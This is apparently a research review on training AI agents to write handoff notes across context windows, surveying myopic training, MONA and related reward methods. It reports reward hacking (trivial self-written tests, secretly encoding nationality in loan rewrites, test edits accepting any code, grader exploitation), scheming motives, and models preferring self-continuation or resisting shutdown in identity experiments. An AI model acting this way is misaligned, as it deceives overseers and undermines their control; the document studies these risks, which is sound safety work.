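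Ten of 30 Q-learning agents ended up cooperating most of the time, and in longer runs the cooperation lasted for 50,000 rounds. The agents always learned to defect unless they were given a favorable start, with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and an initial state as if they had just cooperated.

These agents acted as if they were investing in the next round only because training had given them a misleading estimate of the current round's reward. So when an agent gives up present reward, that is weak evidence that it cares about the future, unless the researcher also knows how the behavior arose.

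### Moving agents between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each agent to a different copy after every round. An agent that cooperates still gives up 0.5 reward, but the next agent to arrive in that copy gets the benefit, so cooperating gives the agent's competitors an advantage.

Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen under plain myopic training, and no Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time. Swapping was less effective with populations of ten agents and selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

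Swapping failed in a more realistic test. Krueger and colleagues built a simple simulation of a news site, in which showing users an article makes them more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less. The recommendation system is supposed to predict clicks, but it can also improve its score by making its audience more predictable. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate and changed the audience faster. Swapping systems between copies of the site had little effect on the audience changes. It also made learning harder for systems that didn't use population-based training, because the copies had developed different audiences and a system that had adapted to one was poorly prepared for the next.

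A long software project might have the same problem. To use swapping on the password-reset agent, a developer could let it write its time-zone note and then give the codebase to a different agent, without rewarding the first agent for what the second does. This would remove the first agent's incentive to invest in later windows, but also its incentive to write a good note. The second agent would inherit design choices it might not understand.

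### Trying the test on language models

A later post, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, takes up the same game for language models. It calls a system "consequence-blind" if it doesn't act in order to influence its environment, and warns that a system without this property might seek power or manipulate the people it interacts with. Cooperation in the game would be a small, measurable sign that a model isn't consequence-blind.

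Related experiments in *Coopshift* (2026) vary what a model is told about the future rather than how it was trained. In seven games, models saw the same record of past play and made one decision in round 41. One prompt said that this was the final round. The other said that there was a 99% chance of another round, that later rounds would reveal the model's actions, and that the goal was to earn the most points in the long run.

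The second prompt raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on the game and the version of the model. If the models reliably gave up present points for later ones, the prompt should have raised cooperation wherever cooperating earned more points later. Even a consistent increase could have come from following instructions, because the second prompt also gave the model a long-term goal.

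## Can handoffs be rewarded without rewarding what later sessions achieve?

Yes. A developer can have a reader score each handoff before the next session starts, so that nothing in that session affects the reward. Training then gives the agent no reason to influence later work except in ways that look good to the reader. One team used roughly this method to train a small model to write conversation memories, with good results. Several other methods also judge handoffs more directly than a shared final score does, but most still depend on what happens after the handoff.

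### Approval without outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed the general form of this idea in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training credits each action only with that step's reward, but part of the reward comes from an overseer who judges how useful the action will be later.

The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In a multi-step hack, an early action that looks harmless sets up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover such plans because it credits the early action with the later reward. In state s, it teaches the agent to choose the action a that maximizes

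r(s, a) + γV(s′)

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from the next state onward. MONA maximizes this instead:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The agent's own future rewards no longer appear, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which variables the agent has an incentive to control. They draw a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it affects. The agent has a control incentive on a variable if some path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward that counts toward the action. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after that, and all the later rewards count. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every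 state and reward until the episode ends. With MONA, the agent has a control incentive only on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval.

The theorem covers only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue multi-step hacks because of a "character" its developers gave it, even if reinforcement learning never encouraged those hacks.

### Writing tests for a later step

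One of their experiments involves a kind of handoff. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code with those tests in view. A separate model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed, so the agent could make the coding step easier by writing tests that were correct but trivial.

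With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, then write code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. On average over ten training runs of each method, the MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests.

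Both agents worked under the same scoring rules, except for whether the code's score counted toward the tests. The test score ignored thoroughness, so the MONA agent had no incentive to write thorough tests, but it had no incentive to write easy ones either. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary coding agents.

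### Scoring a note before the next window runs

The same method could train the password-reset agent to write its time-zone note. Suppose a reader who sees only the first window and the summary correctly estimates that the note raises the feature's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. If the first window's own result also counts, the note's advantage is +0.25, the same as when the developer waits for the real result and adds the two scores.

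Now suppose the agent could also change a test file so that the tests accept any reset code. This raises the feature's measured chance of success from 0.8 to 0.95 without making the feature more likely to work. A shared final score gives the change an advantage of +0.15. If a reader scores the change instead, the agent has no incentive to make it, because the reader will mark it down if they spot the problem and has no reason to give it extra credit if they don't understand it. This protection holds even if the reader fails to recognize some bad plans, as long as they don't approve changes without seeing how they help.

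The developer also has to decide how much work counts as one step. MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits inside a single step. If a step is a whole context window, the reader may have to evaluate a million tokens of work at once. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest step the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided the agent couldn't do unacceptable harm within it.

They also describe a compromise in which an action gets credit for rewards over the next M steps, and approval replaces any rewards after that. A developer could use this to credit a note for rewards in the next window but not in the one after. Unlike a discount factor, this method has a definite cutoff. The cutoff isn't completely clean, though, because rewards from further ahead will have shaped the agent's behavior in the next window.

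### When the reader sees what happens next

A reader could judge a note more accurately by giving it to another model and checking whether that model finishes the feature. But an experiment with loan applications shows why this is risky.

In the experiment, the agent rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent could therefore score higher by secretly passing nationality along.

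With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent did this through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's even though the figures were identical. With MONA, the agent didn't learn to do this when the approval came from a model that read only the rewritten application.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed how they calculated approval. A frozen model, which training no longer changed, made the loan decision from the rewritten application, and its result became the approval score. The agent went back to encoding nationality in its tone. It had no future reward of its own to gain, but it could raise its approval by influencing the frozen model's decision.

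Using a critic to predict the outcome has a related problem. CompactionRL's critic learns from the results of past attempts, so if hidden messages tend to raise the final score, it could learn to predict higher scores when they appear. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about an overseer who consults a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the rewrite without knowing why the prediction was high.

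Other graders also use information from later in the task. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) trains a model to score every memory operation separately, but that model reads the complete attempt and the correct answer. Li and colleagues had a model grade how useful each of their summaries was, based partly on what the agent did next. They used those grades only to evaluate the summaries. Using the grades as a training reward would give the agent a reason to influence the next window.

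### A quiz after each session

*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) provides the closest working example of rewarding a handoff before later sessions run. It trains Qwen3-4B to maintain a memory of conversations spanning dozens of sessions.

Before training, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote five questions about each session and its connections to earlier ones. During training, Qwen3-4B produced eight alternative memory updates for a session, and another model tried to answer the questions using each one. The reward for an update was

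r = v × (c / 5) × (1 − 0.8l)

where v is 1 if the update is in a valid format and 0 otherwise, c is the number of correct answers, and l, from 0 to 1, measures how far its length falls outside an acceptable range. An update with four correct answers and an l of 0.25 would earn 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Training credited each session only for its own quiz, so nothing in later sessions could change the reward.

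On LoCoMo, a test with a different kind of conversation from those used in training, Qwen3-4B started at 68.1%. Imitating memories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised this to 81.7%, and adding the quizzes raised it to 84.2%. When only one session in eight had a quiz, the score was 80.9%, slightly below imitation alone. Frequent feedback on individual sessions therefore seems to help learning, apart from any effect on safety. Shen and colleagues didn't run the same training with one shared final score, so we can't tell how much, if at all, the short horizon reduced performance.

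The model answering the quiz is somewhat like the frozen model making loan decisions, because the agent has an incentive to write whatever leads that model to the right answers. But the quiz model can only answer questions about the past, so the agent can achieve much less by influencing it than by influencing a model that can approve a loan or edit a codebase.

A quiz for the password-reset agent might cover why the codes expire early, which file sets the expiry time and what the agent still has to build. The agent would learn to record those facts, but might not learn to record a useful detail that the question writer hadn't thought of.

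### The costs of approval

MONA agents are unlikely to learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant, so an overseer judging it at the time would probably have discouraged it.

Handoffs could have the same problem. A reader who expected a summary to cover everything in Cursor's long summary prompt might have marked down Composer's shorter summaries, even though they worked better.

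A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the result an expert could expect after taking over from that point, then with perfect optimization the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can consider many actions at each step and choose the one that leaves the expert in the best position. If the approval reflects the best possible continuation, the agent's behavior is optimal. But real readers have to estimate these values, and they will sometimes be wrong.

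*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from small trained models. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera then sees the box and ends the episode. If the agent blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and score twice. In the original results, ordinary reinforcement learning produced this hack 91.5% of the time. MONA with exact approval never produced it, and the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

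With the best of Heath's trained approvers, the agent never hacked either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that fails this often has few opportunities to cheat, so the result doesn't show that trained approvers are safe, though it does suggest they may be hard to make useful.

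Approval also gives the agent an incentive to flatter or mislead the reader. If the agent says it confirmed the time-zone mismatch, its note will probably score better than if it says it only suspects one, even if it never checked. Zhang and colleagues saw similar behavior in early experiments, when Qwen3-8B frequently exploited the model that graded its answers. They began screening answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length before grading them. Those answers could be checked against a correct one, but it is harder to check whether a note will be useful.

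Farquhar and colleagues think single-step deception of this kind is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps. But in January 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because monitoring could still catch most reward hacking and the loss in performance wasn't yet justified.

### Rewarding summaries that preserve behavior

*RECAP* gives a summary a higher reward if the agent behaves in the next window as it would have with its full history. This comparison doesn't require a reader.

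For each token the agent writes after a compaction, the training software also calculates how likely the same model would have been to write that token with the original history in view. RECAP measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of each possible next token given the summary, and q is its probability given the full history. The total for a summary is

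D = Σ KL(π(· | h̃, x) ‖ π(· | h, x))

where π is the model, h̃ is the context with the summary, h is the original history, and x is everything since the compaction. The sum covers the tokens the agent writes before the next compaction or the end of the task. The reward for the summary is −D.

Suppose the password-reset agent has two possible next moves, checking the clocks or rerunning the tests. With its full history, it would check the clocks with probability 0.9. After a vague summary, that probability falls to 0.1, which gives a KL of about 1.76. After a summary that mentions the time zones, the probability is 0.8 and the KL is about 0.04.

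RECAP also trains the actions that follow a summary. If a token would have been more likely given the full history, training makes it more likely given only the summary. The agent therefore learns both to write better summaries and to use them better.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with a window of 32,000 tokens and compared RECAP with training on the final score alone:

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus (search) | SWE-bench Verified (coding) |
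|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Final score and summary reward | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Final score and training of later actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| Full RECAP | 62.8% | 51.1% |

Full RECAP gained 4.6 points on search and 4.3 on coding. The summary reward alone lowered the search score by 1.5 points and raised the coding score by 1.1, so the improvement can't come from better summaries alone. Search scores varied by up to about four points between evaluation runs, so the smaller differences in search are hard to interpret.

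RECAP's summary reward doesn't depend on whether the next window succeeds. If the agent would have followed a bad plan with its full history, a summary that keeps it on that plan still scores well. The reward also discourages the agent from using the summary to push its successor toward something new, because that would increase the divergence between the model with the summary and the model with the full history. But the agent can still influence its successor through files or through plans it wrote earlier in the history, since both versions of the model see the files and the full-history version sees the plans.

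But the reward still depends on later behavior. An agent might be able to raise it by steering the next window toward routine work, where the summary and the full history lead to nearly the same tokens. The published training code averages the divergence over the tokens in the window, so a few important differences could barely change the average if most of the text is predictable.

All the versions in the table also keep the final score, so RECAP's incentivized episode is as long as before. The divergence reward reaches only to the next compaction, but adding it doesn't cancel the long-range incentive from the final score. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) has the same limitation because it scores each memory update with a verifier but also rewards every update for how well the finished memory answers questions.

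### Rewarding information

*InfoMem* (2026) points out that two summaries that lead to the same correct answer get the same final score, even if one is much more useful. Some researchers therefore reward a summary for the information it contains.

In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a scientific paper in chunks of about 500 tokens while keeping a summary of at most 500 tokens. Another model then answered multiple-choice questions using only the final summary. During training, a critic that knew the correct answers scored every version of the summary in two ways.

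The score for useful information is

(1/|Y|) × [ln q(Y | z) − ln q(Y | no summary)]

where Y is the text of the correct answers, |Y| is its length in tokens, z is the summary, and q is the probability the critic assigns. If the summary doubles the probability of a one-token answer from 0.3 to 0.6, it earns ln 2, or about 0.69. A summary that adds nothing earns 0.

An agent could raise this score by inventing plausible facts that happen to fit the answers. The other score discourages this by measuring how much more likely the summary's wording becomes when the critic is given the previous summary and the new chunk. Invented claims don't become more likely, so they add little or nothing to that score.

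The question scores below give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −⅓ for a wrong answer:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting only | 31.3% |
| Imitating the most informative of eight summaries at each step | 29.1% |
| Imitating summaries written by a stronger model | 38.8% |
| Information rewards only | 50.3% |
| Final score only | 54.4% |
| Information rewards and final score | 66.4% |

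Training on information rewards alone did nearly as well as training on the final score alone, without rewarding the agent for whether the later reader answered correctly. But the information rewards aren't myopic, because each summary's reward includes the information scores of later summaries, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. This gives the agent an incentive to preserve facts for those summaries. In the combined method, the information rewards shrink to zero partway through training, and the agent is then trained only on the final score.

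Jeong and colleagues argue that choosing the most informative summary at each step fails because it fills the limited space with details from the first chunk. The 29.1% result fits this explanation, but that model also learned by imitation, which did poorly here in any case. Shen and colleagues' short-horizon training worked well, perhaps because most of the memory was in a database that could keep growing, so recording one fact didn't force out another. Myopic rewards probably do more harm when a handoff has to be very short.

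Information rewards can also give an agent a reason to influence people. In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues trained a model to track a simulated user's goals and preferences. If they had rewarded it only for accurate predictions, it could have benefited from steering the user toward predictable behavior. Subtracting the accuracy of predictions made without a summary reduces this incentive, because a predictable user is easy to predict with or without one.

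### Checking form and copying examples

Checks on a note's form take little compute, and rewarding notes for passing them seems to give the agent very little incentive to influence later windows. But Zhang and colleagues paid the bonus for valid notes only if every note in the attempt passed, so a valid first note could lose its bonus because of an invalid one two windows later. Scoring each note as soon as the agent writes it would avoid this, though false notes could still pass.

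Imitation removes the reward. The model learns to reproduce a fixed set of examples that its own behavior can't change. Imitation accounted for most of the improvement in Shen and colleagues' experiment, but in Jeong and colleagues' it produced a model whose errors accumulated over 25 updates. By the end, 11.6% of the claims in its summaries contradicted the paper, compared with 0.5% for the prompted model. It had learned from good earlier summaries but had to build on its own flawed ones in use.

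Later outcomes can still influence the examples, as they did when GLM-5.3 wrote Zhang and colleagues' example notes in hindsight. A model trained on such examples might learn to prepare for later windows without ever being rewarded for it.

The table compares the options. The performance figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Signal | Does it depend on later events? | What the agent has reason to influence | Measured performance |
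|---|---|---|---|
| Shared final score | Yes, until scoring | Anything that affects the score | 58.2% on search and 46.8% on coding in RECAP's comparison |
| Approval from a reader who sees only the handoff (MONA) | No | The current step and the reader's opinion | Prevented the hacks in the test-writing and loan experiments |
| Approval based on a frozen model's results | Yes, in a trial run | The frozen model's actions | Hidden nationality returned in the loan experiment |
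| Quiz after each session (MemBuilder) | No later session affects it | The memory and the quiz answers | 84.2% on LoCoMo, compared with 81.7% for imitation alone |
| Preserved behavior (RECAP) | Yes, the next window's actions; the final score also counts | How the next window acts, and the final result | Gains of 4.6 points on search and 4.3 on coding |
| Information content (MaxIM) | Yes, later summaries; the final score also counts in the full method | What later summaries contain, and the final result | 66.4% with the final score, 50.3% without it |
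| Note form (MEMENTO) | Partly, because later notes must also pass | The form of all the notes | 66.3% when combined with imitation and a reward for correct answers |
| Imitation of good notes | Not directly, but outcomes may affect which examples developers choose | Nothing during training | 81.7% for MemBuilder, 42.4% for MEMENTO and 38.8% for MaxIM |

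## Does a trained handoff writer care about future sessions?

Nobody knows whether a trained handoff writer cares about future sessions. An agent might write excellent handoffs because it wants later sessions to succeed, out of habit, or because the note is part of its current job. Training would reward it equally in each case. Searches of recent research found no experiment that makes an agent choose between its own reward now and a later session's success. Based on the arguments and indirect evidence, it is easier to explain why an agent would aim to finish the current task than why it would have a general concern for later sessions.

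### Four reasons to write the same note

Suppose four versions of the password-reset agent write the same time-zone note just before compaction, each for a different reason:

- Habit: a request to summarize triggers the kind of text that scored well in training, and the agent has no aim regarding what happens to it.
- Workmanship: the agent wants to do its present job well, and a good note is part of the job. It doesn't mind what anyone does with the note afterwards.
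- Finishing the task: the agent wants the password-reset feature to work, whichever window completes it.
- General concern: the agent wants later sessions to go well, whatever they are working on.

In each case, the model in the next window reads the note, fixes the mismatch and builds the page. All four agents score 1 and get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favor one motive over another. The motive an agent ends up with may depend on what the model was like before training, since training tends to strengthen whatever was already producing the note.

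Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about AI motives in general. It describes three families of motives that can all produce the behavior training favors most. "Fitness-seekers" want influence over how the AI behaves in deployment, or a close cause of that influence, such as reward. "Schemers" want something that this influence would bring about. "Kludges" are mixtures of narrower motives that happen to add up to the favored behavior. A handoff writer could easily be a kludge, with a habit of summarizing, a preference for tidy work and some wish to see tasks finished.

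A trained handoff writer could also be writing for the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if it adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. They compare this with a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right end of a game level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, but the difference was visible only when the coin was somewhere else.

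### Where their behavior would differ

The equivalent of moving the coin is to change what the note is good for:

| Situation | Habit | Workmanship | Finishing the task | General concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness asks for a summary but says nobody will read it | Writes the usual summary | Probably still writes a good one | Spends the effort on the page instead | Spends the effort elsewhere, or leaves the information in a file |
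| The window is about to close and nobody has asked for a summary | Writes nothing | Writes a note only if it sees notes as part of the job | Saves a note | Saves a note |
| The user cancels the feature, but the harness still asks for a summary | Writes the usual summary | Writes a good one | Has no reason to take care over it | Records whatever could help other work |
| A lesson would help an unrelated project next month, at a small cost to this task | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it | May record it |

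These predictions hold only if the developer hasn't told the agent what to do. For example, if the developer asks for lessons from each run, an agent motivated by workmanship will record them as part of its job.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar test with keys in place of notes. The agent reliably used keys that opened a door on the way to the goal. It also picked up the key in 17% of runs where the key had no use, so it seems to have picked up keys partly out of habit.

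The quality of a note is weak evidence of its writer's motive. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had chains of eight agents play small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played one life and then wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next player. All six models learned less this way than when a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything.

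Liu then let each writer read the records of all the earlier lives, without changing the request or the length limit. This recovered most of the loss in the games where the loss had been largest. One model's notes went from stating 24% of a game's rules to 47%. The model presumably cared about the next player as much as before, but it had more information. Instructing writers to record their evidence or keep a ledger made little difference. A bad handoff may therefore come from an agent that hasn't understood its task, and a developer can't conclude from better handoffs that the agent cares more about the reader.

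Højmark and colleagues have a way to separate motives by changing a model's beliefs. They train two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learns that graders reward a certain feature of code while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate(grader wants the feature, other authority doesn't) − rate(other authority wants it, grader doesn't)

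where each rate is how often that copy's code has the feature. If the rates are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favor. In a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that came before any safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on.

The same method could work for handoffs. One copy of the agent would learn that graders reward detailed notes but later sessions never read them. The other would learn that later sessions depend on the notes but graders ignore them. The first copy should take more care with its notes if the agent is writing for the grader, and the second should take more care if the agent wants the work to continue.

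### Why training might produce a longer aim

If a model cared about later sessions in general, that would be a beyond-episode goal, because it would cover sessions whose outcomes can't affect training. Carlsmith gives several reasons why a model might develop such a goal anyway.

The simplest reason a trained handoff writer might care about future sessions is that goals don't usually come with a time limit. A model that has five minutes to solve a math problem might learn the goal "solve the problem I've been given", and could still care about the solution after the five minutes are up. Similarly, an agent that wants to finish a password-reset feature would still want someone to finish it after the agent's own attempt ends, even though no training update could reward the agent for that. This goal extends beyond the episode, but it ends when the feature works.

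A goal without an end date may also be simpler to learn. "Leave useful notes" requires less detail than "leave notes that are useful until the tests run".

Models may not measure time as developers do, either. The incentivized episode covers a stretch of calendar time, but Carlsmith points out that a model might track tokens or steps instead, and might not notice if a user took a day to reply. It would then have trouble learning a goal that stops exactly where scoring does. Chained rollouts probably make this harder, because a window that opens with a summary looks much the same whether the score is one window away or twenty. Lu and colleagues' search agent, for instance, did even better when they allowed it far more summaries than in training. Any of the four motives could explain this, but what the agent learned kept working past the length of its training rollouts.

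Longer episodes may make beyond-episode goals more likely. Carlsmith reasons that a model trained on month-long episodes gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences, and may acquire habits of attention that would help it pursue a longer-term goal. Writing handoffs is practice of this kind, since the agent has to predict what a later reader without its current context will need. Carlsmith also suspects that a model trained to care about a whole year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future, but he calls this intuition hazy and can't find a good justification for it.

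Training on short episodes can still teach a model to pursue long-term goals. A developer who wants to maximize profit over a year can't wait a year for each reward, so they might reward actions that look likely to be profitable. The model might then learn to pursue long-term profit, or only to impress whoever is judging. Carlsmith adds that such judgments may be too imprecise to distinguish one long-term goal from another. A reviewer might correctly predict that a note will make a codebase easier to maintain, but be unable to tell whether the agent wants the project to succeed or its own design to survive.

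A model may also have long-term concerns from its earlier training. It has read a lot of text by people who write handoffs because they care about a project or their colleagues, and it might imitate their concern as well as their notes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that even myopic training such as MONA wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

Carlsmith is more skeptical of two further routes. In one, a model starts with a tangle of impulses, reflects on what it "really wants", and settles on a goal with no time limit. Some people who think hard about ethics end up caring about the very distant future, but many don't, and it isn't clear that AI systems need to reflect like this to do their jobs.

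In the other, training itself lengthens the model's horizon. A model that understands how training works, and cares about what happens afterwards, has a reason to score well so that training won't change its goals. If its existing goal earns less than the maximum reward, giving it a longer-term goal could raise its score. But training changes a model in small steps, and each step would have to raise the score. Carlsmith compares this to turning a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future by slightly adjusting his synapses. Intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable, so this may be possible even though it sounds impossible. Even if it is, an agent that already writes excellent notes out of habit or workmanship would gain little reward from the change.

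### Why it might not

The main argument on the other side is that training never directly rewards a beyond-episode goal, and penalizes one whenever it reduces reward within the episode. In Carlsmith's example, a model given five minutes to solve a math problem spends them writing a passionate letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The letter might make an eventual solution more likely, but the model gets no reward for it. The argument applies equally to month-long episodes, because an agent still loses reward if it sacrifices performance within the episode for anything after it.

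How much it loses depends on the sacrifice. In the earlier example, saving the user's database preferences for next month's project reduced the chance of success on the current task by 0.01. If that chance fell from 0.80 to 0.79, a researcher would need about 13,000 attempts with the note and 13,000 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Training would discourage the note on average, but only weakly. Carlsmith uses the term "slack" for the room training leaves for goals that earn slightly less than the maximum reward. A concern for later sessions could survive a lot of training if it rarely reduced the chance of success by more than 0.01. Some of its effects, such as clear function names, would also help with the current task.

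Developers could increase the pressure by offering the agent such trades on purpose. For a model that might have learned to want gold coins forever, Carlsmith suggests letting it give up coins in this episode for more coins later, and training against that choice. A developer could likewise let the password-reset agent leave a test failing in order to save notes for an unrelated project, then penalize it for doing so. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because after that it might turn down the trade to protect its longer-term goal. The training could also make the agent worse at keeping lessons that users want, unless it still recorded them when asked.

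A goal can also be limited to the episode without mentioning time. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that cares whether its answer is honest but not what the answer leads to. An agent that wants its note to be accurate and complete would have a similar goal, which is close to the workmanship motive.

Not everything an agent does has to serve a goal, either. Carlsmith thinks much of human behavior comes from local habits and impulses, such as taking a cookie when passing the jar without having decided to. He expects AI systems at around human level to be partly like this. A harness's regular request for a summary would reliably trigger such a habit.

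For an agent trained on separate tasks with required summaries, these arguments favor the three narrower motives. This training doesn't require a general concern for later sessions, and acting on that concern sometimes lowers reward. The case is weaker for agents whose rewards cross sessions, including some of the memory-writing models, because helping a later session can be part of what they are trained to do. Even a general concern wouldn't make an agent a schemer in Carlsmith's sense, because a schemer also has to understand its training and perform well in it as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AI systems.

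### Helping another session without caring about it

Even if an agent gave something up for another session, that wouldn't prove it cared about that session. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. STOP gives the agent +1 reward and ends the environment, so no more episodes follow. DEFERENCE gives the agent −1 reward but gives +10 to the agent from the previous episode.

An agent that cares only about its own reward seems to have an easy choice, because STOP is worth 2 points more. But consider how the same choice looked to the agent before it. That agent could stop and get 1. Or it could press DEFERENCE, lose 1, and gain 10 if its successor deferred too. If p is the probability of that, deferring was better when

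10p − 1 > 1

or when p was above 0.2. So the earlier agent had a reason to let a successor exist only if it expected the successor to defer.

The current agent might then wonder whether it really exists yet, or whether its predecessor is simulating it to find out what it would do. If it is being simulated, pressing DEFERENCE makes it more likely that the agent will exist, and an agent that valued existing might give up the 1 point. Philosophers call this kind of problem a counterfactual mugging, because the agent gives something up in its actual situation for the sake of a situation that might have occurred. The essay suggests that an accurate prediction might have the same effect as a simulation. It also raises the concern that an agent in deployment could reason the same way and defer to the values of its past versions.

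A handoff could create a similar situation if an early session decided whether to start a later one, and the later one could raise the early session's score by cleaning up that session's code. The later session might clean up the code even if it didn't care about the early session or the project.

A commenter on the essay thinks current training works against this, because policy-gradient training teaches reward-seeking agents not to give up reward in such cases if the cases come up in training. Any agent that training can score already exists, and it scores higher if it presses STOP. The commenter expects more cooperation if developers also select between whole agents, as Krueger and colleagues did with population-based training.

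### Who does the agent think it is writing to?

Composer wrote a summary while getting *Doom* to run, in which it listed unfinished work "for the next assistant" and marked one set of changes as important for "the other assistant". Someone might write to a colleague this way, though the reader would be the same model with a new context.

The wording doesn't seem to come from the very short summary prompt that Cassano and Rush describe, but other harnesses do use such language. The compaction prompt in *The Handoff Tax* (2026) refers to the recipient of the work as "another coding agent", and the agent that continues is told that "a previous agent" worked on the task. Composer may have seen similar prompts in its training data.

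The phrase is weak evidence about how Composer regards its successor. It comes from one summary by an early version of the model. Training gave every token in a successful rollout the same credit, so "the next assistant" could have become more likely even if it didn't help. Even if Composer does think of its reader as a colleague, any of the four motives could be behind the note, since people write to colleagues out of habit, professionalism, a wish to see the job finished, or real concern.

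Other models also seem to regard even an exact copy as someone else. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open models about another deployment with the same parameters, memories, goal and preferences, running separately, and asked whether it was them or a different individual. The models said it was them less than 1% of the time. But that deployment ran alongside the model, while a later session takes over from an earlier one.

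### What models choose for a successor

Hao and Ho then trained the models to give a different answer. They wrote 1,200 short dialogues for each of five definitions of "I": the model's parameters, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues explained what the model was and what would end it, but expressed no wishes or values. They trained each of the five models on each definition, producing 25 new versions.

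In one scenario, the model is building a more capable successor at its operator's request and will retire when the successor is ready. It can train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts the model's instructions above the operator's, or as a separate individual that follows the operator.

In another, the model chooses training examples for a successor. The examples come in six equal groups, each with a different definition of identity, and the model can keep the groups equal or expand one to half of the total. The last column shows how often the model expanded the group that matched its own definition.

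| What the model learned that it is | Continuation | Old model's instructions first | Follows the operator | Expanded its own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity training | 4% | 0% | 96% | — |
| Its parameters | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% |
| Its running process | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% |

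The models chose continuation much more often when the successor could share what they had learned to identify with. A newly trained successor can share a model's family or goal, but not its parameters or running process.

The operator in this scenario asks for a successor but leaves its configuration to the model, so a model that chooses continuation doesn't disobey anyone. Hao and Ho overstate the case when they describe these models as reproducing themselves against the operator's instruction.

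In a third scenario, models chose whether their successor should keep their family, goal or preferences when no backup would remain. Models that identified with one of these kept it at least 94% of the time, and Hao and Ho conclude that they wanted to continue themselves. But three of the five models also made the same choice for the successor of an unrelated deployment. On average across the three models and three definitions of identity, they kept the original's attribute 95% of the time for their own successor and 87% for the unrelated one, so most of the effect looks like a general preference for continuity. The models without identity training also kept their preferences 98% of the time.

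These choices were all answers to hypothetical questions, and the models gave up nothing by making them, so the results don't show that a model would work harder on a note for its successor. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so the results might vary with another run.

A later session normally runs on the same parameters as the one before it, and usually has the same preferences and goal. After training, models that identified with their parameters, goal or preferences recognized the identical deployment as themselves 70% to 83% of the time. This suggests that an agent that cared only about itself could also start to care about later sessions, without becoming any less selfish, if it learned to count them as itself.

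Teaching an agent that it is only its current process might avoid this, but it could also give the agent less reason to prepare for a successor and more reason to object to being replaced by one. When Hao and Ho proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to an identical deployment, models that identified with their process approved 11% of the time, compared with 47% before identity training.

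### The missing experiment

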